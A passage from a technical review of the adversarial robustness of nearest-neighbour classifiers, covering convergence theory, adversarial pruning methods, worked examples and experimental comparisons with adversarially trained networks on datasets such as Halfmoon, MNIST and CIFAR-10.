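Legible 1s and 7s have almost no label noise, so the conditions on k may be far stricter than necessary for MNIST. Where η is exactly 0 or 1, a fixed k can be enough. Wang and colleagues show this for inputs x such that, around every location within r of x, the ball that holds a share p of the population contains only one class. If that ball contains at least k training points, the vote at its centre is unanimous. For a fixed k, every ball that holds a share p of the population very probably contains at least k training points once n is larger than a constant times d log n / p.

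In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) studied classes that are more than 2r apart. They proved that the robust accuracy of k-NN for any change smaller than r tends to 100% as the training-set size n grows, provided only that k/n tends to zero, so k = 1 is allowed. They derive this from a condition that covers many methods that classify by weighted votes. The condition is that, for any two distances a < b, after an adversary moves an input by up to a, training points farther than b from its new location carry almost no weight in the vote. k-NN satisfies this because, when n is large, at least k training points lie very close to the original input. These points are at most slightly more than a from the new location, so the k nearest neighbours are within b.

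Some methods that are consistent for clean accuracy don't satisfy this condition. One is the histogram classifier, which divides the space into cells, keeps splitting those that contain many training points, and outputs the majority label in each cell. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give an example with two equally common classes on a line. The positive class fills the interval from 0 to 0.25 and the negative class the interval from 0.5 to 1. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 never receives a training point, so the histogram gives it the default label, here negative. An adversary who can move inputs by 0.1 can push every positive input above 0.15 into that cell. These are 40% of the positive class, so robust accuracy stays at 80% however much data there is, while clean accuracy approaches 100%. 1-NN puts its boundary near 0.375, which the adversary can't reach from either class.

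They also measured robust accuracy on Halfmoon while increasing n. In one version they added no noise to the half circles, which left the classes far enough apart for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. In the other they used noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 and removed training points to separate the classes before training. (The 2018 experiments used 0.2.) With the largest training sets, the results were approximately:

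| Halfmoon version | Size of change (ℓ∞) | 1-NN | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.1 | 100% | 50% |
| Noise, after pruning | 0.09 | 80% | 70% |

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri computed exactly the smallest change to an input that would alter 1-NN's prediction, so the 1-NN figures do not depend on the strength of an attack. On data without noise, a larger training set may even have made the histogram less robust. They attribute this to its cells shrinking as n grows, which leaves more empty cells with the default label near positive inputs.

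The experiment varies n within one dataset, which the 2018 comparison of Halfmoon, Abalone and MNIST did not do. But the data have only two dimensions, and the theorem gives no convergence rate, so separated classes in 15 dimensions could need far more examples before 1-NN comes close to its limit.

### Error that more data cannot remove

If the classes are not separated, an adversary can cause errors even with unlimited training data. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri describe an extreme case in which every input is within distance r of inputs where η is above 1/2 and inputs where it is below. The Bayes classifier then has a robust accuracy of zero, while a classifier that always outputs 1 reaches 50%. A k-NN classifier that approaches the Bayes classifier as n grows would therefore lose robust accuracy.

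Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, separate this error from the error due to a shortage of data. They define the excess robust error as the share of inputs that an adversary can get misclassified with a Euclidean change of at most r, minus the ordinary Bayes error. If η has smoothness s in every direction and the margin exponent is β, the best excess that any method can guarantee is of order

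n^(−s(1+β)/(2s+d)) + ψ(r).

The first term is the minimax rate for clean accuracy. The second does not contain n. When sβ < 1, it is

ψ(r) = r^(s(1+β)/(s+1)),

and when sβ > 1 it is r. At sβ = 1 it is also r, except for a logarithmic factor if s is above 1. (In the paper's notation, β is the smoothness and α the margin exponent.)

The two terms arise because excess robust error is, to within a factor of two, the excess clean error plus the share of inputs at which some permitted change alters the output. A classifier can often reduce one only by increasing the other. Suppose η is above 1/2 except in an interval of length h, where it dips below 1/2 by about h^s. Outputting 1 throughout adds about h^(s+1) to the clean error. Outputting 0 inside the dip avoids that, but it creates two boundaries, and an adversary can push inputs within r of either one across it. Outputting 1 throughout is therefore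 better when h is below about r^(1/(s+1)), which is 0.1 for s = 1 and r = 0.01. Either choice leaves some error, even if η is known exactly. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, full knowledge of the distribution does not change the order of ψ(r).

With s = β = 1 and all constants set to 1, a change of size 0.1 adds 0.1 to the error in any dimension. The term that depends on n varies much more:

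| Dataset | Statistical term | n at which it falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Halfmoon | 0.02 | 100 |
| Abalone | 0.25 | 32,000 |
| MNIST, 1 versus 7 | 0.98 | 10^393 |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 0.97 | 10^393 |

On a problem like Halfmoon, most of the excess error would come from the attack, and more examples would hardly reduce it. In seven dimensions with 500 examples, the shortage of data causes more error than the attack does.

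The attack term is this large because the adversary responds to the finished classifier. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier result by Xing and co-authors that, for s up to 1, random changes and attacks planned from the true η alone add only about r^(s(1+β)). In the same example, this is 0.01 instead of 0.1.

In this theory, robust accuracy improves with more data no more slowly than clean accuracy does, but it can need a different classifier. Zhang and colleagues use a local polynomial classifier, which divides the cube into boxes and fits a polynomial to the labels in each. For clean accuracy, the boxes should have sides of about n^(−1/(2s+d)). Under attack, the sides should be no shorter than about r^(1/(s+1)), however large n becomes. Similarly, k in k-NN would grow in proportion to n once n is large enough. In two dimensions with 2,000 examples, s = 1 and r = 0.1, k would be about 200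 instead of the 45 that suits clean accuracy.

A method tuned for clean accuracy can therefore be suboptimal under attack. In one dimension with s = 1, β = 1/2 and r = 1/√n, the best excess robust error is of order n^(−3/8). A method that also has the best possible rate for clean accuracy can only reach n^(−1/3). These rates differ by a factor of n^(1/24), which is 1.4 for 2,000 examples and 1.8 for a million, so the loss is modest in this case.

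Zhang and colleagues compared their method with two nearest-neighbour methods that prune the training set, using breast cancer data with 569 cases and three measurements per case. They trained on 80% of the cases and averaged the test error over 17 attack sizes from 0 to 0.08. The average error was 6.4% for their method, 8.9% for k-NN after pruning and 9.6% for the modified 1-NN of 2018. The data had about 150 training examples per dimension, more than Abalone, yet both nearest-neighbour methods did worse than Zhang and colleagues' method at every attack size. Zhang and colleagues were testing their own method, and the comparison covers only one real dataset.

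*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the decision boundary of the Bayes classifier with that of the classifier that has the lowest robust error. With unlimited data, the two boundaries are at most about √r apart, or about r apart if the Bayes boundary is smooth. A similar guarantee holds for a training set if n is at least of order r^(−Cd), with C between 1.5 and 3. For r = 0.1, that is between a thousand and a million examples in two dimensions, and at least 30 billion in seven. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary. The paper's rough estimate of the number needed is log(1/r)/r^d, which still grows exponentially with d and is about 23 million in seven dimensions.

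Neither theory describes MNIST well. Zhang and colleagues assume that inputs occur throughout the unit cube, with a density bounded above and below by positive constants. Images of digits do not fill the cube. A rate based on their intrinsic dimension might be much better, but the theorem does not provide one. Morris and colleagues assume that both labels are possible at every input that occurs, which is hardly true of a clear image of a 1.

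The assumption about the density also makes the attack term unavoidable. If inputs occur everywhere and η is continuous, η can cross 1/2 only where inputs occur, so an adversary can push some of them across any boundary placed there. If the classes have an empty gap between them, as the MNIST images that Yang and colleagues measured appear to, a boundary in the middle of the gap withstands every change smaller than half the gap's width. The attack term then vanishes for small changes, and the remaining difficulty is getting enough examples to put the boundary there. The upper bound is for local polynomials with boxes chosen for robust accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues do not prove that k-NN can match it.

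## Measured robust accuracy on dense and sparse data

1-NN is robust when training points with different labels are far apart. Real training sets usually contain some close pairs with different labels, because of noise or because the classes touch. Yizhen Wang and Kamalika Chaudhuri, with different co-authors, have proposed two methods that remove training points until no such pairs remain and then run nearest neighbours on the rest.

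### The modified 1-NN of 2018

Wang and colleagues considered keeping the largest set of training points in which different labels are more than a distance r apart. They decided against it because this set is unstable even when n is large. Their algorithm instead starts by marking points that it must keep:

1. For each training point, average the labels of its k nearest training points, including the point itself. If the average is above 1/2 + Δ, the point's confident label is 1. If it is below 1/2 − Δ, the confident label is 0. Otherwise the point has none.
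2. Mark a point if its own label matches its confident label and every training point within distance r has that same confident label.
3. Find the largest set that contains all marked points and in which points with different labels are more than r apart.
4. Run 1-NN on this set.

The set in step 3 always exists, because two marked points within r of each other must have the same label. The number of neighbours is k = 3 ln(2n/δ)/Δ², where δ limits the chance of a misleading vote. Wang and colleagues used Δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.1, so a label is confident only when more than 95% of the neighbours agree. This means 157 neighbours vote when n is 2,000, and 136 when n is 500.

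Their theorem gives a robustness radius of at least r − 2τ at inputs within a small distance τ of a marked point. This bound appears to be too large by a factor of two. Every remaining point with another label is more than r from the marked point, and so more than r − τ from the input. The (b − a)/2 bound then gives only r/2 − τ. No proof could guarantee a much larger radius, because two remaining points with different labels can be barely more than r apart, and the 1-NN boundary runs halfway between them.

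### Adversarial pruning

In 2020, Yang and colleagues proposed a simpler method called adversarial pruning. It finds every pair of training points that have different labels and are at most 2r apart, then removes the fewest points needed to leave no such pair. The distance is 2r so that a boundary halfway between two remaining points with different labels is at least r from each.

With two classes, an algorithm can efficiently find the smallest set of points to remove, because every pair to be separated has one point from each class. With three or more classes the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. A greedy method removes at most twice as many points as necessary and leaves the remaining points fully separated.

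The two methods approach different classifiers as n grows. The 2018 method becomes robust wherever the Bayes classifier is robust. Adversarial pruning is meant to approximate the classifier with the highest possible robust accuracy for changes of size r, which Yang and colleagues call the r-optimal classifier. Unlike the Bayes classifier, the r-optimal classifier would assign label 1 to, for example, an island of label 0 much smaller than r inside a large region of label 1. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri later proved that nearest neighbours after adversarial pruning approach the highest possible robust accuracy, for changes slightly smaller than r.

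### Six points on a line

Suppose six training points lie on a line, with k = 3 and Δ = 0.1, so that two matching labels out of three count as confident.

| Point | Position | Label | Labels of its three nearest points | Confident label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| E | 9 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
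| F | 10 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

C looks like a mislabelled point. Because of it, 1-NN outputs 0 between 2.5 and 4, and an input at 2.2 has a robustness radius of only 0.3.

If points with different labels must be more than 2.5 apart, C conflicts with both B and D. Removing C resolves both conflicts, so adversarial pruning removes it. The 2018 algorithm also removes C because it marks every other point. With C removed, 1-NN outputs 1 everywhere up to 7, and the radius at 2.2 rises to 4.8.

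If the required distance is only 1.5, B and C are the one conflicting pair. Removing either point resolves the conflict, so adversarial pruning might remove B and keep C, the mislabelled point. 1-NN would then output 0 at 2.2. The 2018 algorithm has marked B, so it has to remove C.

A required distance of 5 is too large for these data. C now conflicts with A, B and D, and D conflicts with E and F. Both methods remove C and D, which moves the boundary from 7 to 5.5. If the true label is 1 for inputs up to 7, the classifier is wrong between 5.5 and 7, and the radius at 5 falls from 2 to 0.5. Pruning can therefore reduce both clean accuracy and robustness near a boundary that was already correct.

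### The 2018 experiment

Wang and colleagues tested their method on Halfmoon, Abalone and MNIST 1 versus 7. They compared it with ordinary 1-NN and with two versions of adversarial training for 1-NN. One version adds a copy of each training example altered by the attack under study, and the other adds copies altered by every attack in the experiment.

In the white-box tests, the adversary knows the classifier and its training data. The direct attack finds the nearest training point with a different label and moves the input towards it. (The printed formula moves the input away from that point, probably because of a sign error, since the published examples show 1s with the faint shadow of a 7.) The kernel attack uses a smooth approximation of 1-NN in which each training point z counts towards its label with weight e^(−‖x − z‖²/c). The adversary uses the approximation's gradient, which 1-NN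 lacks, to decide whether to raise or lower each coordinate.

In the black-box tests, the adversary did not have the training data, so it queried the classifier to label other examples and trained an imitation on them. The imitation was either a kernel classifier or a neural network.

Under white-box attack, the pruned classifier was more accurate than all the alternatives on Halfmoon and Abalone at every attack size. On MNIST it was slightly less accurate than the others for small attacks and more accurate for large ones. The black-box results were similar. Pruning was again ahead on Halfmoon and Abalone, and behind on MNIST for small attacks based on the neural network.

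The neural-network attack was weak against all the nearest-neighbour classifiers. It slightly altered many pixels, including some that are dark in both 1s and 7s. Brightening such a pixel moves the image away from both digits, so it may not change which training image is nearest.

### What pruning cost in clean accuracy

The paper's appendix contains accuracies on unmodified test inputs, but only for the black-box stand-ins and not for the nearest-neighbour classifiers themselves. The stand-ins reached 61% to 69% on Abalone and 95% to 99% on MNIST. The appendix also lists how often each stand-in agreed with the classifier it imitated. When two classifiers disagree on a two-class problem, exactly one of them is right, so their accuracies can differ by no more than the share of disagreements. For the kernel stand-ins this gives:

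| Dataset | Classifier imitated | Stand-in's accuracy | Agreement | Possible accuracy of the classifier itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfmoon | 1-NN | 95.6% | 95.5% | 91.1% to 100% |
| Halfmoon | Pruned 1-NN | 94.9% | 97.6% | 92.5% to 97.3% |
| Abalone | 1-NN | 61.3% | 72.6% | 33.9% to 88.7% |
| Abalone | Pruned 1-NN | 62.5% | 90.9% | 53.4% to 71.6% |
| MNIST 1 versus 7 | 1-NN | 98.9% | 99.3% | 98.2% to 99.6% |
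| MNIST 1 versus 7 | Pruned 1-NN | 95.4% | 97.6% | 93.0% to 97.8% |

On MNIST the two ranges do not overlap, so pruning reduced clean accuracy there. The neural-network stand-ins also imply a loss, of 2 to 6 percentage points. The pruned classifier was therefore less accurate before any attack, which would explain its deficit under small attacks. On Halfmoon and Abalone the ranges are too wide to show whether pruning reduced clean accuracy.

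The way Wang and colleagues chose r probably made this loss larger. For each dataset, they picked the value with the highest validation accuracy against the largest attack in the experiment. A value of r that suits large attacks can remove more points than is sensible for small attacks.

Wang and colleagues note that after a Euclidean change of 3, the MNIST images produced by the effective attacks are ambiguous even to people. A classifier that keeps the original label after a change of about that size isn't clearly right, which also qualifies the advantage on MNIST under large attacks.

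### Whether sparsity explains the MNIST result

Wang and colleagues attributed the difference between the datasets to the size of the training set relative to the dimension. This is plausible because their algorithm needs 157 neighbours that resemble the point at their centre. If 2,000 training points fill a ball evenly, the 157 closest to its centre lie within 28% of the ball's radius in two dimensions, but within 84% in 15 dimensions. The vote in 15 dimensions therefore covers such a wide region that it is weak evidence of the label at the centre.

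The same calculation puts Abalone close to MNIST. The 136 closest of 500 points lie within 83% of the radius in seven dimensions, or within 65% if the measurements vary in only three independent directions. Yet pruning performed best on Abalone at every attack size. Label noise could explain this better than density. Abalone has many close pairs with different labels, which make 1-NN's predictions easy to change, and removing them can help even if the confidence votes are poor. Clear images of 1s and 7s have few such pairs. Three datasets are too few to decide between these explanations.

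### How close the attacks came to the smallest change

The comparison also depends on how strong the attacks were. Wang, Liu and colleagues showed that moving an input straight towards a training point of another class can require an arbitrarily larger change than the smallest one that fools 1-NN. Suppose an input lies at (0, 0), the nearest correct training point at (9.5, 3) and the nearest wrong one at (10, 0). Moving the input straight towards (10, 0) changes the output after a distance of 0.75. Moving it almost at right angles to that line, away from the correct point, changes the output after only 0.12.

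This matters more in high dimension, where the input and the two training points are often about equally far from one another. The route from the input straight towards the farther training point is then about twice as long as the shortest route to the plane midway between the two training points, measured up to where it meets that plane.

Yang and colleagues measured the difference using an exact attack, which for 1-NN finds the smallest change that succeeds. They measured changes by ℓ∞ size, after scaling every feature to run from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change that each attack needed to fool ordinary 1-NN:

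| Attack | Halfmoon | MNIST 1 versus 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.058 | 0.070 |
| Straight line | 0.070 | 0.161 |
| Kernel imitation | 0.102 | 0.262 |
| Black-box search | 0.129 | 0.251 |

The straight-line attack overestimated the smallest change by a factor of 1.2 on Halfmoon and 2.3 on MNIST. The kernel attack overestimated it by factors of 1.8 and 3.7, even though Yang and colleagues used a stronger version, which changes the input in many small steps instead of one. The 2018 attacks therefore probably made 1-NN look more robust than it was, especially on MNIST. The effect on the comparison with the pruned classifier is unknown, because the attacks may have overestimated the smallest change more for one classifier than for the other.

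### Nine datasets with an exact attack

Yang and colleagues tested adversarial pruning on nine two-class datasets, which did not include Abalone. They reduced the images in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small grey-scale pictures of clothing) to 25 features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. One reason they gave was that methods like nearest neighbours are normally used in low-dimensional spaces. An attack on these features can change an image only along those 25 directions, and a change of 0.07 in a feature is not the same as a change of 0.07 in a pixel.

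For the main results they set r = 0.3, so the remaining points with different labels were at least 0.6 apart. The last column shows how many times larger the average smallest change became:

| Dataset | d | n | n/d | Points removed | Clean accuracy, before and after | Increase in smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfmoon | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 43% | 92.0%, 84.0% | 2.8 |
| T-shirts versus shirts | 25 | 12,000 | 480 | 39% | 80.0%, 76.5% | 2.6 |
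| Diabetes | 8 | 568 | 71 | 33% | 69.5%, 66.0% | 4.7 |
| Fourclass | 2 | 662 | 331 | 32% | 100%, 75.0% | 3.1 |
| Forest cover | 54 | 2,000 | 37 | 29% | 72.5%, 68.5% | 4.4 |
| MNIST 1 versus 7 | 25 | 13,007 | 520 | 14% | 97.5%, 96.5% | 1.4 |
| Dresses versus sandals | 25 | 12,000 | 480 | 13% | 100%, 98.0% | 1.2 |
| Australian credit | 14 | 490 | 35 | 7% | 80.5%, 82.0% | 1.6 |
| Cancer | 10 | 483 | 48 | 2% | 95.0%, 95.0% | 1.4 |

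The increase does not follow n/d, the number of training examples per dimension. The two clothing tasks have the same number of training images and features, but pruning multiplied the smallest change by 2.6 for T-shirts and shirts and by only 1.2 for dresses and sandals. MNIST had 520 training examples per dimension in this experiment, compared with 2.6 in 2018, and pruning still helped much less than it did on Halfmoon. If having too few examples per dimension had been the main obstacle in 2018, pruning would probably have helped more here.

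The share of points removed is a better guide. On the five datasets where pruning removed at least 29% of the points, the smallest change became at least 2.6 times as large. On the four where it removed at most 14%, it became at most 1.6 times as large. Pruning helps most where many points with different labels are close together, which depends on how much the classes overlap. (More training examples also produce more close pairs, so density still has some influence.)

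Dimension had a separate effect in this experiment because pruning used ℓ∞ distance while 1-NN used Euclidean distance. A separation of 0.6 guarantees that 1-NN withstands any Euclidean change below 0.3 at a remaining training point. An ℓ∞ change of size t can have a Euclidean length of t√d, so the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is 0.3/√d. This radius is 0.21 for Halfmoon and 0.06 for the image datasets, regardless of the number of training examples.

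### When larger changes do not mean higher robust accuracy

The last column overstates the benefit of pruning in some cases. Yang and colleagues averaged the smallest change over 100 test inputs that each classifier labelled correctly, so the average excludes inputs that the classifier mislabelled because of pruning. On Fourclass, the pruned classifier mislabelled a quarter of test inputs even without an attack.

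The Diabetes dataset shows that the average can be misleading. The pruned 1-NN had a clean accuracy of 66.0%. A more heavily pruned 3-NN was just as accurate, although it gave every test case the same answer, which no adversary can change.

The setting r = 0.3 was also too large for some datasets. With r = 0.1, pruning removed 15% of the Halfmoon points and increased the average smallest change from 0.058 to 0.151, while clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point, or one test input out of 200. Raising r to 0.3 increased the smallest change only to 0.161 and lowered clean accuracy by another 7.5 points. On MNIST, r = 0.1 removed just three of 13,007 training images and had almost no effect. Pruning with r = 0.5 increased the smallest change from 0.070 to 0.118, but clean accuracy was only 81.0%.

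On MNIST, ordinary 3-NN was as robust as 1-NN pruned with r = 0.3 and had higher clean accuracy (98.5% compared with 96.5%). The smallest change that altered the prediction averaged 0.097 for both. The 0.097 for 3-NN comes from an approximate attack and may be somewhat high. The error is probably small, because the same kind of approximation gave 0.073 for 1-NN, where the exact value was 0.070.

Adversarial pruning increased the smallest change needed to fool 1-NN by more than the 2018 method did on five datasets and by the same amount on the other four. Adversarial training made 1-NN easier to fool on eight of the nine datasets. It adds altered copies of training points with their original labels, and some of these copies probably end up close to points of the other class, which reduces the distance between the classes.

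### 1-NN on 135 image tasks

In the largest comparison, Hagai and Weiss tested 1-NN, without pruning, against neural networks trained by TRADES. This form of adversarial training searches for altered images during training and penalises the network if its output changes. Hagai and Weiss used three ten-class datasets, CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and made a two-class task from each of the 45 pairs of classes in each dataset. They used the original pixels, and 1-NN measured Euclidean distance.

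In the ℓ∞ tests, the adversary could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table contains averages over the 45 tasks, using the TRADES settings that worked best for each task:

| Measurement | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN, clean accuracy | 99.56% | 97.42% | 75.11% |
| 1-NN, ℓ∞ attack on training images | 100% | 96.01% | 100% |
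| 1-NN, ℓ∞ attack on test images | 79.40% | 72.68% | 58.76% |
| TRADES, ℓ∞ attack on test images | 97.09% | 79.13% | 73.36% |
| 1-NN, ℓ2 attack on test images | 85.42% | 71.16% | 52.96% |
| TRADES, ℓ2 attack on test images | 0.71% | 2.07% | 27.87% |

On MNIST, 1-NN misclassified fewer than one test image in 200 before the attack and about one in five after it. The tuned networks had almost the same clean accuracy as 1-NN but lost less than three percentage points under attack.

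The gap in robust accuracy between training and test images shows the effect of having too few examples, since every training image is its own nearest neighbour. The gap was 21 percentage points on MNIST and 41 on CIFAR-10, although both had roughly 5,000 to 6,000 training images per class. CIFAR-10 has the higher intrinsic dimension, but pixel distance also matches its labels less well, so dimension alone may not explain the larger gap.

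### An impossible result for MNIST

The ℓ2 figures for MNIST cannot be right as reported. Hagai and Weiss set the ℓ2 limit to 8.4, which is 0.3 × √784, the length of a change that shifts every pixel by 0.3. The ℓ2 test therefore allowed every change that the ℓ∞ test allowed. If both tests used the same images and pixel scale, robust accuracy can't be higher under the ℓ2 attack than under the ℓ∞ attack, but the reported values are 85.42% for ℓ2 and 79.40% for ℓ∞. For the other two datasets, the ℓ2 figure is no higher than the ℓ∞ figure.

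Using different test images for the two attacks would not explain a six-percentage-point difference. Each average covers 45 tasks with 100 test images per task, so chance differences should be around one point.

The 85.42% also looks impossible on its own. If images of two different digits are less than 16.8 apart, an adversary who can move each by 8.4 can turn both into the image halfway between them, and a classifier can give that image only one label. Even if their strokes don't overlap, two digits can be more than 16.8 apart only if together they contain the equivalent of more than 282 fully white pixels, which is 70% of the 20 by 20 box that holds a digit. Few pairs contain that much white, so almost no classifier could get much more than half of the images right under this attack. The ℓ2 attack may have used a different pixel scale, in which case its effective size was smaller than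 8.4.

The 79.40% for ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST is also uncertain until someone finds the error. Hagai and Weiss could calculate robust accuracy exactly for 1-NN, so a weak attack should not be the cause.

### Comparisons with other methods

Hagai and Weiss conclude that 1-NN is more robust than adversarially trained networks when ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks are both counted. This conclusion rests on the ℓ2 results, since the tuned networks did better under ℓ∞ attacks on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, where the figures are consistent, 1-NN had nearly twice the networks' accuracy under the ℓ2 attack. It also beat almost all of 69 published robust networks under this attack, but those networks had been trained against ℓ∞ changes, and the ℓ2 limit of 1.74 was more than three times the 0.5 used in the standard benchmark. Hagai and Weiss do not recommend 1-NN on raw pixels for image classification, because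 its accuracy with a finite training set is too low.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that 1-NN could have a lower robust error than a convolutional neural network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A classifier can be robust without storing every training image. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) studies a method that compares an input with representative points called prototypes. On MNIST, it reported the best guaranteed robustness to ℓ2 changes at the time among methods whose guarantees do not rely on random sampling.

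*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested kernel methods, which are related to nearest-neighbour classifiers but learn a weight for every training point. On five image datasets and three tabular datasets, they generally lost accuracy more slowly under attack than neural networks trained without altered examples. Their accuracy under attack was up to 40 percentage points higher with several classes and up to 70 points higher with two, at nearly equal clean accuracy.

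On some datasets, the kernel classifiers were about as robust as adversarially trained networks. For a typical Fashion-MNIST image, fooling one kernel classifier took a larger change than fooling an adversarially trained network. Yadav and colleagues found these changes with standard attacks, which may have missed smaller changes that would also work. The kernel classifiers also differ from k-NN because they use learned weights, so these results don't measure k-NN's robustness.
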